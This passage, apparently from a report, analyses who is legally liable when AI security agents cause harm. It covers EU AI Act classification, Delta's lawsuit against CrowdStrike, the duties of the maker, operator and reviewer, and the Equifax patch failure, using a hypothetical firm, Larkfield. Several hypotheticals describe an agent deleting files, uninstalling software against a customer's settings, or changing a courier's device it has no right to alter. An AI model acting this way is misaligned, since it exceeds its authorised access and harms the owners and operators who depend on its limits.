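Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends partly on what it protects. The Act's high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure such as power grids, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, gives an example of each. An AI system that watches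 a power company's network for cyberattacks is not high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies in the data used to keep the grid stable can be, if the government has designated the operator as a critical entity. An agent that did both jobs probably wouldn't qualify for the exclusion, because it would no longer be used solely for cybersecurity.

The exclusion is less certain for an agent inside a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Commission explains that the AI is covered only if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product requires an assessment by an outside body. According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the draft guidelines mention cybersecurity AI as potentially covered. For example, the maker of a hospital infusion pump might build in an agent that installs patches and restarts the pump. If a mistaken restart could stop a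 patient's medicine, the agent is probably a safety component, even though its job is security.

The guidelines aren't settled. The Commission published them in May as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and two months later the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI that has no safety role and is used only for things like convenience, automation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The pump's agent would therefore probably still qualify as a safety component.

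The amendments also removed industrial machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules instead. The amendments kept the wording of the oversight duty but delayed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

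A hospital could also create a high-risk system by using an ordinary security agent for a purpose its maker never intended, and it might then take on the legal duties of a maker. The amendments require the original maker to give technical help in such cases, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The oversight duty probably would not cover Larkfield's use of an agent on office laptops and a web server.

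### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The best-known lawsuit over a damaging security update is Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike over its faulty update of July 2024. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and claimed more than $500 million in losses. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta says CrowdStrike installed the update "without its knowledge or consent", with hardly any testing and without releasing it in stages.

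In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for computer trespass and gross negligence, which is a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error in its update by testing it on a single computer, and the judge considered this enough for the negligence claim to proceed, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports. The trespass claim includes an allegation that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door in Delta's computers.

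News reports give different impressions of who won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta can pursue "much of its lawsuit". Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasises that the judge dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. It also notes that Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim could succeed. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or trespassed.

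CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta and Georgia law limit any damages. According to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that a limit will apply. If so, Delta could win and still recover only a small part of its losses. The security association ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft also criticised Delta for how it handled the outage and for refusing their help. If Delta could reasonably have restored its systems sooner, CrowdStrike may not have to pay for the whole disruption.

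No later ruling, verdict or settlement seems to be public as of early December 2026. Separately from the lawsuit, the US government investigated Delta's outage and closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Delta had to answer to the government for the disruption even though a supplier's update had triggered it.

The trespass claim matters most for security agents because Delta had willingly installed CrowdStrike's software, so the dispute is about how far that permission went. The faulty update bypassed customers' settings for delaying new versions. A customer who had turned off automatic removal could make a similar complaint if an agent then uninstalled a program by some other method.

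### The agent's maker, its operator and the reviewer

Applying this reasoning to security agents is an inference, and the answer would vary with the country and the contract. The maker would face the most legal risk if it sent every customer an untested new version of the agent that began deleting files, which would closely resemble Delta's complaint. A mistake on Larkfield's payroll laptop would be harder to blame on the maker, because no test on the maker's computers could have included Larkfield's script. Larkfield might instead argue that the maker should have made the agent check for scripts or warned that it didn't.

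A contract can leave the customer with most of the loss even if the agent's maker is at fault. Suppose Larkfield pays $60,000 a year for the agent and the contract limits the maker's liability to one year's fees. In the earlier example, a mistake on all 400 laptops cost $2 million, so Larkfield would bear 97 percent of that loss. Before buying, Larkfield should find out whether the limit still applies if the maker is grossly negligent or the agent ignores a customer's settings.

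A new EU product liability directive may soon give individuals another route to compensation. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data without proving that the maker was careless, though they must show that the product was defective. Larkfield couldn't use the directive to recover its business losses, but an employee might be able to claim for family photos the agent destroyed.

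The operator chooses which machines the agent can reach and what it can do there, so people outside the company will probably hold the operator responsible first. The operator is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The case was a small claim about a fare, and other courts don't have to follow it, but a company is unlikely to have less responsibility for a program with administrator rights than for a chatbot.

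Trespass could be harder to prove against an operator than negligence. Georgia's computer trespass law, for example, requires that the person knew they had no authority. If Larkfield's inventory wrongly listed the courier's scanner as its own, Larkfield might have been careless without knowingly trespassing. If the inventory correctly named the courier as owner and the agent had a standing approval to change the scanner anyway, Larkfield would have a much weaker claim that it didn't know.

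In many countries an employer is liable for mistakes its staff make in the course of their work, so the employee who approves an action will usually not be the one who pays for the damage. A reviewer who knowingly approves a change to somebody else's server is in a worse position than one who misses a hidden script. Even a reviewer who isn't liable could lose their job, so Larkfield should record what each request showed and how long the reviewer had to decide. If Larkfield gave one administrator 2,000 requests and a minute for each, the approvals would be poor evidence that anyone had taken reasonable care.

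Insurance may not quickly settle who pays for the damage either. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer told a court it owed nothing for the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already fully compensated United. A company that relies on insurance for an agent's mistakes should check whether the policy covers damage caused by the company's own software as well as by attackers.

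### Liability for leaving a flaw open

A company can also be liable for failing to act. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software it used on its websites. A patch was already available. Equifax's security team ordered staff to install it within 48 hours but didn't make sure they did, and a later scan failed to find the vulnerable system. Attackers used the flaw to steal data about 147 million people.

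In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another federal agency and US states. A missed patch was central to the case, but the settlement also covered other failures the FTC alleged, such as storing passwords in readable text and not separating databases from the rest of the network. In January 2022 the FTC cited Equifax when it warned companies that it could take legal action if they failed to take reasonable steps against a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library.

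The legal risk of waiting should be counted with the other costs. In the earlier example, waiting a week to install an approved patch on its payroll database would save Larkfield $3,000, at an expected cost of $350. Adding a possible $200,000 penalty to the $500,000 loss from a break-in raises that expected cost to only $490, so Larkfield should still wait. The total loss would have to exceed about $4.3 million for patching immediately to be cheaper.

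Managers may worry more about acting than about waiting. If an agent's command stops the payroll, everyone can see which command did it and who approved it. But if an unpatched flaw leads to a break-in six months later, it may be hard to say which of many small delays was to blame. Reviewers could therefore reject good patches to protect themselves.

An agent makes delays easier to trace. If the agent's log records that it found a flaw on Monday, asked for approval, and was still waiting when attackers broke in on Thursday, Larkfield can't claim it didn't know about the flaw. Deleting the log would make matters worse. Larkfield can protect itself better by recording why it waited, what it did to reduce the risk, and when it planned to reconsider. For the payroll database before the supplier approved a fix, that record would include the supplier's restriction and the firewall rule.

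The same applies when the agent finds a flaw on a device that Larkfield has no right to change. Larkfield can't patch the courier's scanner, but if it knows about the flaw and leaves the scanner connected, it may have to explain that decision to anyone harmed by a break-in. Larkfield should tell the courier promptly, keep a copy of the message, and isolate the scanner from Larkfield's systems until the courier has fixed the flaw.
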